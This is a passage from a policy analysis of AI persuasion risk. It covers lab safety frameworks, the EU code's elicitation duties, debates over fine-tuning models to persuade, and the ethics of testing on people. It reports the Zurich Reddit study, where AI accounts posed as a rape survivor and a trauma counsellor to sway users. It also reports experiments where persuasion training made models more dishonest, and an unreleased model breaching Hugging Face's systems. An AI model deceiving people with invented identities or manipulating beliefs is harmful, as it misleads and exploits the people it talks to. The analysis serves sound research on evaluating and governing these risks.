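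Part of OpenAI's reassurance was that anyone planning mass persuasion would choose a different model, because deep research was slow, expensive and had low usage limits. OpenAI launched it for ChatGPT subscribers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI expands API access to deep research models*, the company later made deep research models available through its API, the interface that lets other companies' software use a model. In the system card, OpenAI said it was reconsidering how it assessed persuasion. The card's section on persuasion doesn't mention the API, so that section doesn't support the idea that OpenAI delayed API access because of persuasion risk.

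The later release matters for the risk assessment because developers can automate requests through an API. OpenAI's developer guide, *Deep research*, lists a version based on o4-mini as well as one based on o3. An assessment that relies on a product being slow and hard to use in bulk should be reviewed when the company changes how it sells the product.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with the safety findings the company considers most important for a model it released that September. These findings cover areas including hacking, resistance to misuse, alignment and monitoring, but none measures how far the model can change people's minds. The card reports a test of whether the model avoids encouraging emotional reliance in users under 18. That test measures what the model tends to do in one sensitive situation, so it doesn't show how persuasive the model could be if someone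 wanted it to be.

Google DeepMind has moved towards testing with people. It told Axios that by September 2025 it had developed new evaluations for harmful manipulation (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). King writes that the company plans to study audio, video and images, and models that can take actions. It is also looking for an ethical way to test conversations about deeply held personal beliefs.

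The direct measurements of how well Claude and Grok persuade people come from studies by outside researchers, which also cover several GPT and Gemini models. None of the tests below involved training a model to persuade.

| Test | Models | Method |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025) | Deep research | Prompting |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | Prompting |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | GPT-5.4, ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4.20, two versions of Claude Opus | Prompting |
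| Costello and colleagues, first study | GPT-4o | Refusals removed by training, then prompting |
| Costello and colleagues, later studies | GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 | Prompting |

### When a prompted score is enough

How useful a prompted score is depends on where the lab sets its threshold.

Suppose a lab has decided to add safeguards to any model that is more persuasive than expert humans in text conversations. The models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested already are, so the lab doesn't need to train one to find out. Now suppose the threshold is a shift of 20 points in a similar conversation. The models averaged 13.9 points in the first two experiments, so training would have to increase the effect by 44% to reach 20. The 6% gain that selection gave frontier models in the Levers study would bring it to 14.7 points, while the 51% gain for the small Llama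 would bring it to 21.0. Because the threshold falls between these two plausible estimates, the lab can't tell from the prompted score whether a trained model would reach it.

For a model whose weights stay private, a lab can often limit its tests to prompting the model and selecting among its replies, because most outsiders can't train the model. The lab should still use several prompts, test people in more than one country, and repeat the test for each major release. The newest OpenAI model in these studies is GPT-5.4, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra.

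Prompted tests can also help the lab choose safeguards. Hackenburg and colleagues found that limiting models to short, slow replies removed their advantage over experts. Costello and colleagues found that telling a model to use only true claims cut the effect of its arguments for a conspiracy theory by more than half, but left it about as good at arguing against one. Either measure might make sense for a chatbot that a company runs itself, but someone who has downloaded the weights can delete the instruction.

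A low persuasion score from prompting alone is weak evidence that a model's weights are safe to release, unless the score is far enough below the threshold to leave a generous margin for gains from training.

### Longer contact and higher stakes

Almost all these results come from a single conversation with a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the policy experiments again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the conversations they could follow up, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about a £1 bonus about four and a half months later.

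So the effect of one conversation mostly wears off, but many people talk to chatbots every week. Suppose each monthly conversation shifts someone by 13 points and 40% of the accumulated shift survives until the next. If the conversations add up fully, the shift just after each one approaches:

13 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 22 points

If later conversations only repeat familiar arguments and restore the part of the shift that has faded, the shift never exceeds 13 points. Both assumptions fit the result of a single conversation equally well, but their predictions differ by 9 points, which is more than any gain from persuasion post-training in the Levers study.

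Repeated contact may also persuade people differently from a debate. OpenAI noted in the deep research card that the influence operations it had detected often involved repeated exposure or emotional reliance. A test with a paid participant can't reproduce months of friendly conversation with a companion chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship, romance and mental health among the contexts that still need study.

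High stakes are hard to test because researchers can't ethically try to make people lose their savings or take harmful medicines. They use small bonuses and invented products instead, and people may guard a pension more carefully than a £1 bonus. A change in belief is also a weak guide to what people will do in public. In the study by Costello and colleagues, Claude raised belief in conspiracy theories by 23 points, but the share of people willing to post in support of their theory rose by only 9 percentage points, which could be due to chance. When the models argued against the theories, that share fell by 24 percentage points.

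Elicitation training would not solve these problems. If a lab trained a copy of the model to persuade and tested it in one short conversation, it would get a better estimate of the model's ability in short conversations but learn nothing about what happens after twenty of them. A lab with a limited budget for participants may learn more by having an ordinary model talk to the same people every week for a few months than by training a copy to win a single argument.

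## What company frameworks and the EU code say about persuasion

A company's frontier safety framework is the best public evidence of which dangerous abilities it has promised to test for. Most of these frameworks leave out persuasion. Google DeepMind's includes it with a provisional threshold, and OpenAI's included it until April 2025. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more demanding, because companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess harmful manipulation and to test their models with at least as much skill as a likely attacker.

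### OpenAI's first framework

OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, summarizes it as a plan to limit a model's deployment or development according to its level of risk. The framework tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and models' ability to act autonomously. OpenAI rated each risk as low, medium, high or critical. The company promised not to release a model that still rated high after safeguards, and not to continue developing one that still rated critical.

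A model was rated medium for persuasion if its writing was about as effective as typical human writing, and high if it was close to strong human writing. A model at the critical level could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. Current models would probably rate at least high by these definitions, before safeguards. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, models including GPT-5.4 shifted people's views more than professional canvassers and elite debaters did. The average shift of about 13 points is still far short of the critical level.

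OpenAI also promised to test for the worst known case by running its evaluations on versions of a model with no safeguards, fine-tuned for the kind of misuse being tested. Because persuasion was a tracked risk, this was in effect a promise to train copies of its models to persuade. OpenAI doesn't seem to have done so for deep research, for which it reported only prompted tests of persuasion.

### Why OpenAI removed persuasion

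The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), came out that April and no longer tracked persuasion. Under the new rules, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five conditions:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests can follow how close a model is to causing that harm.
- Severe: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
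- Net new: nobody could do the same thing, at the same scale and cost, with the tools available in 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not meet its conditions, referring to its definition of severe harm but not addressing each of the other conditions. It added that many problems with AI persuasion need systemic or societal solutions.

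Severity is the hardest condition for persuasion to meet. A persuasive chatbot could contribute to thousands of deaths, for instance by talking people out of vaccination during an epidemic. But the harm would result from many people's separate decisions, and it would be hard to work out how much the chatbot had caused.

Some of the experimental evidence also favours OpenAI. Chen and colleagues found chatbots somewhat cheaper than traditional campaigning for each voter persuaded, which hardly amounts to a new capability. Most of the change in opinion in the 2026 experiments had also faded when researchers asked again months later.

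But the consequences of a changed opinion can outlast the opinion itself. A shift that lasts a week can decide an election, and countries seldom rerun an election when voters change their minds. Someone who sends her savings to a fraudster doesn't get them back when she becomes suspicious a month later. So persuasion can meet the final condition in some cases, even if most of its effects wear off.

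OpenAI could have moved persuasion to the second list in its new framework instead of removing it altogether. That list, "Research Categories", is for risks that don't meet all five conditions but that OpenAI still thinks could contribute to severe harm. The company commits to studying how those risks might arise, improving its measurements and publishing summaries where feasible. It moved nuclear and radiological risks there. The framework still covers a small part of persuasion under long-range autonomy, which includes models that can carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction, tricking people when necessary.

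### The dispute over the removal

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued that dropping persuasion was a mistake. *Fortune* quoted several other critics, but an AI safety researcher who spoke to the magazine anonymously thought it reasonable to deal with disinformation through OpenAI's terms of service. The researcher said that persuasion was hard to evaluate before release and posed a vaguer risk than a model helping with a biological attack.

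Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, also found the removal reasonable. He was more worried about the risks OpenAI still tracked. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, he called the standard for safeguards at the high level "super vague".

The difficulty of evaluating persuasion is a weaker argument now than it was in April 2025, because Google DeepMind and several academic groups have since measured how far models shift the views of thousands of people. Their measurements don't show how much harm a given shift would do once a model is on the market, which is probably the better version of the researcher's objection. But biology tests have a similar gap, since a model's score on exam questions doesn't show how many attacks it would cause.

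OpenAI said it would handle persuasion in other ways. Its published rules for model behaviour prohibit using its products to manipulate political views, its usage policies ban political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigators look for influence operations. It also sits on the steering committee of C2PA, which develops technical labels showing where media came from.

Apart from the labels, these measures mainly work when OpenAI runs the model itself. In August 2025, less than four months after dropping persuasion, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss. It can't monitor people who run a model on their own computers, or stop them by closing their accounts. Dropping persuasion is therefore much easier to defend for ChatGPT than for open-weight models, but OpenAI made no distinction between them.

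The April 2025 version also changed how OpenAI tests the risks it does track. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out that OpenAI had dropped the general requirement to test fine-tuned models without including this in its list of changes. OpenAI now says its tests should approximate what the attacker it has in mind could get out of the model. Testers use a version that rarely refuses, along with the best available supporting software. Any further steps depend on the access outsiders will have. For example, OpenAI may fine-tune a model for testing if it plans to release the weights.

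That promise is narrower than the one from 2023 but more sensible, because few outsiders can train a model that stays on the company's computers. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained copies of it for biology and cybersecurity. If OpenAI had kept persuasion on its list, the new rule would have called for training a copy to persuade as well.

### OpenAI's newer documents

OpenAI addressed manipulation again in May 2026, in a separate document. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with Californian and EU rules. In the accompanying announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

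The new document lists four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. It describes what a model can do at each of three tiers for the first three risks, but has no tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI also estimates the probability and severity of harm for the first three, but says it is still in the early stages of developing an approach to manipulation.

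OpenAI argues that many of the risks, such as influence operations, are best addressed by monitoring after release, not by evaluating the model beforehand. Monitoring can find actual campaigns and show which tactics they use, which no study with paid volunteers can do. It can also show how widely a campaign operates, which may matter more than how persuasive each message is.

But monitoring usually can't show how many people changed their minds, because the company sees what its customers generate and not what readers think of it. It also wouldn't necessarily reveal that a new model was much more persuasive than the last one. Monitoring detects a campaign only after it has started, when OpenAI can close the accounts but can't reach the people who have already read the messages. Monitoring is of little use for open-weight models.

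Two principles in the same document would be useful for persuasion if OpenAI applied them there. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. It also sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule that out. Without a threshold for manipulation, OpenAI can't apply the second principle to it.

Events in August 2026 showed how much it can matter whether a risk has a threshold. OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the critical level for cybersecurity. Another unreleased model had already breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*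 (2026). An equally alarming result for persuasion would not have triggered any action under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting that framework. The company's own announcement focused on monitoring, alignment and security, and did not mention persuasion. OpenAI was still using the existing framework on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, said the company was working on a framework to set out its new practices for training models safely.

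### Google DeepMind's exploratory threshold

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own. Version 3.1, from April 2026, still includes it. A model reaches the Critical Capability Level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in "identified high stakes contexts", in a way that could reasonably be expected to add harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind measures the added harm against a world without generative AI, so a model could reach the level even if rival models were just as persuasive.

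The company calls the level exploratory and says it may change substantially. The definition does not quantify how large a change has to be or list the high-stakes contexts. It refers to change "over the course of interactions with the model", which could mean months of conversation, but the tests of Gemini 3 Pro used single conversations. Outsiders can read that Gemini 3 Pro was well below the company's alert threshold, but they can't use the definition to check whether that threshold is right.

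Version 3.1 also introduced "Tracked Capability Levels", lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. Google DeepMind set them for weapons of mass destruction and for models that might undermine human control, but not for manipulation. A model that would be very useful to a fraud ring but posed no severe risk to society might therefore not reach any threshold for manipulation.

Google DeepMind says that when it elicits a model's capabilities, it seeks to use appropriate supporting software, extra computation while the model is running and "other augmentations". It aims to assess the systems that people are likely to build with the model. Fine-tuning could count as an augmentation, but the framework doesn't mention it. The company is therefore free to train a copy of the model to persuade, but hasn't committed to doing so.

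The framework does contain a good argument for such training. Google DeepMind warns that outsiders may put much more effort into elicitation than the company puts into assessing risk, so its evaluations need to be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, because it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder at that than it does. The exception wouldn't make sense for persuasion, because propaganda agencies and campaign consultants may well try harder than an AI company to make a model persuasive.

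The company assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it to outsiders, and reassesses later versions only if they have changed enough. To judge this, it looks at measures such as a model's size and its results on general benchmarks, and may run lighter versions of its danger tests. An update could make a model more persuasive without much change in its size or benchmark results. In the Levers study, OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o made it more persuasive, and a general benchmark might not have detected this.

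For a model that reaches the level, Google DeepMind recommends "Security Level 2+" protection against theft, which includes defences against malicious employees and well-resourced criminal groups. It decided against anything that would slow innovation much, because manipulation does its harm relatively slowly and society has ways to defend itself. Those reasons make sense for a propaganda campaign that people can notice and answer, but they are less convincing for private conversations, which nobody else sees.

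### Other developers

Anthropic left persuasion out of the commitments in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It recognised that highly persuasive models could be risky, but thought the capability was not yet well enough understood to include. That was a fair description of the research at the time, but it is less true after two years of large experiments. Researchers still know little about persuasion over long periods.

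Meta's Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this framework helped shape the five conditions OpenAI adopted two months later. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework and Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, also from February 2025, each covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and a form of AI autonomy or automated AI research. xAI's Risk Management Framework (August 2025) focused on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

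By contrast, the framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory published with Concordia AI in July 2025 treats large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation as a main area of risk. It sets "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning. In a companion report, the laboratory put most of the models it had tested in the yellow zone for persuasion.

Companies revise these documents often, so the table gives the date of each version.

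| Developer | Version | Threshold for persuasion or manipulation | Signed the EU code's safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 and May 2026 | None; the 2026 document lists the risk | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | One exploratory level | Yes, through Google |
| Anthropic | October 2024 | None | Yes |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | None | Yes |
| Amazon | February 2025 | None | Yes |
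| xAI | August 2025 | None | Yes |
| Meta | February 2025 | None | No |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | July 2025 | Red and yellow lines | No |

Five of the six signatories in the table had no threshold for manipulation in these frameworks, so the EU code is a stronger commitment than anything they wrote themselves. The code is also harder to withdraw from quietly. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework after 16 months without needing any outside body to agree.

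### What the EU code requires

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on the providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary code sets out one way to meet them. The duties apply whether or not a company signs the code. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, so it has to show that it complies by other means. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

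The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires every signatory to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. It defines this as the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, whether the target is a whole population or a few people who make high-stakes decisions. OpenAI's definition mentions influence operations and election interference, but not decision-makers. The experiments leave them out too. They measure how far chatbots sway ordinary people who answer surveys, which may be a poor guide to how well a model could sway a minister or a central banker.

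For each of the four risks, a signatory has to develop scenarios of how the harm might happen, run evaluations, and estimate the harm's probability and severity. It also has to define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. It can use other criteria for some risks if tiers are unsuitable, but not for these four.

OpenAI's published approach to manipulation appears to fall short of the code. In it, OpenAI sets no tiers, doesn't estimate severity or probability, and prefers monitoring to evaluation before release, although the code calls for both monitoring and evaluation. OpenAI could answer that the public document is only a summary. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office an unredacted framework, and OpenAI's might contain more than it has published. The code also recognises that companies may find better ways to achieve the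 same safety, but OpenAI would need to show that monitoring is at least as good.

Google DeepMind is closer to the text of the EU code. It has defined a capability level that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached, and it tested that model on people before judging it acceptable to deploy. It is debatable whether the level is "measurable", because the public definition gives no threshold for a substantial change.

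### Whether the code calls for training a model to persuade

Appendix 3.2 of the code requires signatories to elicit a model's capabilities with at least state-of-the-art techniques, such as fine-tuning, to reduce the risk of understating what the model can do. At a minimum, they must match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model in the scenarios the signatories have written.

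The argument that this implies persuasion training starts from a signatory's duty to assess harmful manipulation. The obvious scenario is a government or political group running an influence campaign, and such a group could fine-tune a model if it had the weights. To match that group's abilities, the company would have to fine-tune the model too. The European Commission defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice, so a company can't excuse itself by saying that its competitors don't do this either. The code's examples of evaluation methods also include "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to have a dangerous trait so that they can study it.

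The cost would not put off a serious attacker. The code's security rules describe a typical non-state threat as a group with the resources of about ten experienced professionals, several months and a budget of up to €1 million. That description covers hackers who want to steal a model, not propagandists, but it gives some idea of the kind of opponent the drafters had in mind. Paying human listeners for a long run of reinforcement learning, at perhaps $80,000, would take less than a tenth of that budget.

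The opposite argument is that "such as" introduces examples, so a company can meet the duty without using all of them. It must match the ability of likely misusers, so if they can only send prompts to a model, the company can limit its tests to prompts, tools and selection among replies. The code also says that risk assessment should be proportionate to the risks. According to Mougan and colleagues, a regulator should not demand a burdensome test if a lighter one is at least as effective.

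The company also writes the scenarios. If a scenario describes an amateur with a chatbot subscription, the company's test needs to match only what an amateur could do. The AI Office could object that this leaves out the most dangerous people, but it would have to dispute the scenario before disputing the test.

The code also requires a safety margin that allows for "under-elicitation", among other things, which suggests that the drafters expected tests to miss something. A company can't use this margin as a substitute for the duty to match likely misusers, because the code requires both. A company that has never trained a model to persuade would also have trouble justifying the size of its margin.

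The second argument is stronger for models that outsiders can't train, but the companies that make those models still have a good deal to do under the code. Outsiders can generate several replies and pick the most persuasive without access to the weights, so a company that tests only with simple prompts has not matched what a competent propagandist could do.

For open-weight models, the first argument is better. Once anyone can download a model, it would be hard to defend a scenario that leaves out a skilled group fine-tuning it, and a test that only prompts the model would not match what such a group could do. The same is true if a company's scenarios include theft of the weights. If customers can fine-tune a model through the company's own service, the company would need to at least try fine-tuning it for persuasion through that service to match what they can do. So the code doesn't generally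 require companies to train models to persuade, but an open-weight developer that signs it would need a good reason not to.

The code applies only to models that pose "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can designate others. The Llama model with 8 billion weights, which gained most from persuasion post-training in the Levers study, was trained with less than a tenth of that. A small model like this could be useful to a propagandist while the code does not require its developer to test it for manipulation.

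### Who can check the tests

Before putting a model on the market, a company that has signed the EU code sends the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and what safety margin it used. The public may see much less, so if OpenAI or Google DeepMind had trained a copy of a model to persuade and told only the AI Office, outsiders would have no way of knowing.

Independent evaluators can do some of the work themselves. Once a model is on the market, the code requires signatories to give an adequate number of these evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if one exists. An evaluator with this access could rerun the conspiracy study by Costello and colleagues on a version of GPT-5.2 that didn't refuse, which would fill one of the larger gaps in the evidence. A company can withhold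 access if the model poses no more of the risk in question than a model already judged safe.

The European Commission lets companies provide access through an online service, and this part of the code doesn't mention letting evaluators fine-tune the model. Evaluators could use their own reward model to choose among the company model's replies, but they would probably need the company's cooperation to train the company's model. Under the code, a company may not train its models on the evaluators' conversations without their permission, so a study of persuasion should not end up as training data for a more persuasive product.

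The access also begins only after release, when the company has already decided how persuasive it thinks the model could become. Late access is still useful for a closed model, since the company can add safeguards or withdraw the model. If the model is open-weight, evaluators can download the weights and train it however they like, but everyone else can too.

### Which rules would apply to the trained copy

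If a company trains a copy of a model and the copy turns out to be much more persuasive than the original, most of the rules are rather poorly suited to it, because they concern models that a company plans to release.

Under version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, a model that reaches the manipulation level needs safeguards against misuse only before external deployment. A copy that stays inside the company needs security for its weights, but not refusals or monitoring for abuse. Google DeepMind considers background checks and access restrictions enough to address the risk of misuse by employees.

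But a persuasion test needs people to persuade, usually from outside the company. The framework lets the company skip the full assessment when it shares a model externally in a low-risk way, for example with a few trusted testers, provided an internal body accepts the remaining risk. Volunteers from a survey website don't fit that example well, because they are the people the copy is meant to influence and there may be thousands of them. A sensible company would decide before training whether such a study counts as external deployment.

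OpenAI ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for a model fine-tuned from one below the high threshold, unless there is reason to expect a significant increase in capability. Elicitation training aims to produce such an increase, so the exception would apply for biology or cybersecurity. But OpenAI has no threshold for persuasion to compare the fine-tuned model with. The controls OpenAI introduced in August 2026 might cover the training if it involved tools. However, the monitors it describes check for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards, so they might not detect a model lying to a volunteer about a tax policy.

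The EU code is more useful here, because it treats versions fine-tuned for different purposes as versions of the same model. Signatories must protect a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them. Models less capable than one that anybody can already download are exempt, though the code has no guidance on how to apply this to a copy that is ordinary in most respects but unusually persuasive. If the exemption doesn't apply, the company must keep protecting the copy for as long as it has it, which is a practical reason to delete it after the tests.

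## Harm from the training and the testing themselves

A persuasive copy of a company's model can do damage even if the company never releases it. The people it argues with during the tests are the most directly exposed. Training may also make the copy dishonest, and someone could steal it or reuse part of it for another purpose.

### The University of Zurich experiment on Reddit

The best-known case of harm to participants involved researchers linked to the University of Zurich, not an AI company. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users. People post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that makes them reconsider. The forum bans undisclosed AI, but the researchers didn't tell its users or moderators about the study until afterwards. The accounts posted 1,783 comments,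 according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

The researchers, who have stayed anonymous, described their method in a draft called *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). They randomly assigned each post one of three kinds of reply. The first came from ordinary models that had seen only the post. The second came from the same models, but they also had the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the person's posting history. The third came from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas. In every case the software drafted several replies and a model picked one to post.

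| Who wrote the reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models with personal details | 18% | 13–25% |
| Ordinary models | 17% | 12–23% |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on successful comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |

The fine-tuned model did about half as well as the ordinary ones. That fits the Levers study, in which imitating persuasive conversations added almost nothing. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the ordinary replies came from a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, and the fine-tuned ones from GPT-4o alone. The results also leave out more than half of the 1,061 posts the accounts replied to, because those posts later disappeared from the forum. And a delta is partly a courtesy, and doesn't show whether the person still held the new view a week later.

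The AI accounts invented personal histories to support their arguments. One claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and another a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to the moderators' announcement (AI Incident Database, *META*, 2025). The researchers let all of these through, although they said they had checked every comment to make sure it wasn't harmful.

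Ethics review did not prevent this either. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the university's ethics committee reviewed the plan in April 2024 and called it "exceptionally challenging". The committee recommended that the researchers tell participants as much as possible and follow Reddit's rules, and they did neither. According to the moderators, the team also switched from the "values based" arguments in the approved plan to personalised and fine-tuned ones without going back to the committee, so the part of the study most like elicitation training never had its own ethics review.

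The researchers contacted the moderators in March 2025, and the moderators told the forum about the study in late April. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Sara Gilbert of Cornell University thought the study had harmed the forum itself, since people might no longer trust that they were arguing with humans. Debriefing individual users would do little to repair that harm.

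At first the university told the moderators that it had formally warned the principal investigator, but that the risks were minimal and suppressing publication would be disproportionate. It later said that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before starting the study, so the university wasn't responsible. If that is right, the committee that reviewed the plan had no authority over the people who carried it out. Reddit's chief lawyer threatened legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers apologised, and the university told Research Live that they had decided "of their own accord" not to publish (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*). By then the draft had been online for days, and Retraction Watch kept a copy.

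The researchers argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, sets out when that might justify studying people without their consent. The study must carry no more risk than daily life, there must be no other way to answer the question, and the knowledge must be valuable enough to justify the study. The researchers must also tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Hurst would have required the moderators' permission too, and thought that posing as a trauma therapist probably made the study too risky to qualify.

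An AI company would also struggle to show that it had no other way to find out how persuasive a model is. Experiments with paid volunteers can answer most of the question, and OpenAI's ChangeMyView test used a saved copy of that forum. Testing on a saved copy can't show whether anyone changes their mind, but it doesn't deceive the forum's users.

### What consent and debriefing leave unsolved

In a laboratory study, people know they are taking part and can leave. Akbulut and colleagues added review by an ethics committee, fictional products and a debriefing with a compulsory quiz. These precautions remove most of what was wrong with the Reddit study, but participants may still leave with their beliefs changed.

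A field experiment suggests that openly persuasive conversations affect people more than hidden persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) assigned 3,160 participants to different chatbots. One chatbot spent eight weeks quietly arguing against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. It shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 points.

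This is reassuring about hidden influence on the average user, and it suggests that months of exposure don't necessarily add up to a large effect. But laboratory studies use open persuasion, so a lab is most likely to change participants' minds in those studies. A small average effect also wouldn't excuse deceiving people who never agreed to take part.

Some of the change can last for weeks, as the follow-up to the Levers study found, even if most of it fades within months. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* reports that factual conversations with a chatbot "durably reduced" such beliefs. *Science* has flagged a better-known paper on chatbots and conspiracy theories for inconsistencies in its analysis, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, but a reanalysis gave results of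 similar size. Misleading conversations might have lasting effects too.

A debriefing works best when the model has made specific false claims that someone can correct. In the most persuasive conversations in the Levers study, each person read about seven inaccurate claims. A general warning that the chatbot may have been wrong doesn't identify those claims, so a lab would need to check each transcript and correct it individually. The chemtrails case from Costello and colleagues is encouraging because a second conversation more than undid the effect of the first. To find out whether a debriefing worked, the lab would have to measure participants' views again, since a quiz can only confirm that they read it.

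True but one-sided arguments are harder to undo. Suppose a copy persuades someone to oppose a congestion charge using only accurate facts. The lab has no false claims to correct, and the person may be glad to have learned the facts. The lab can present the best case for the other side. It can also have the copy argue for the charge with half the participants and against it with the rest, so that the study doesn't push public opinion in one direction. Even so, each participant may leave with the view the copy argued for.

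Consent has a further problem when the model is new. Participants can't weigh the risk of talking to an unusually persuasive copy if the lab doesn't yet know how persuasive it is. A stopping rule would help. If ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the earlier rule of thumb for group sizes gives this number for an effect of 12 points:

16 × 20² / 12² ≈ 44 people per group

So a lab could pause after about 50 people per group, debrief them, and measure their views again before recruiting thousands. It should also stop once the copy is clearly above its threshold, because more conversations would expose more people without changing the decision. The arithmetic shows that such a pause is feasible, but the debriefing could still fail for the first 50 people in each group.

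### Training for sales, votes and approval

In the Levers study, persuasion post-training tended to make models less accurate, at least when a reward model chose the replies. Models rewarded for winning people over in other ways have shown similar side effects in experiments.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Llama and Qwen, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played 20 different audience members and chose between competing messages. The researchers trained the models to imitate the winners, and in one version also to predict what the audience thought of each message. They had told the models to stay truthful. Another model then checked the messages for harmful content.

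The table gives results for the version that also learned from the audience's thoughts. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained model, minus 50 percentage points.

| Task and harm | Model | Gain (points) | Harmful messages before | Harmful messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
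| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |

El and Zou report these harms as relative increases, which look more alarming than the absolute ones. Llama's 14% rise in misrepresentation amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. Qwen's 189% rise in social media disinformation is more serious, at about 31 more posts per thousand, but Llama became more accurate on the same task. When the researchers simulated the audience differently, misrepresentation and populist rhetoric still rose on average, but election disinformation did not.

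The gain in persuasiveness carried over to people in the one case El and Zou tested. Human raters preferred the trained Llama's product description in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. So training against simulated listeners can make a model more persuasive to people, along with a modest and uneven increase in dishonesty.

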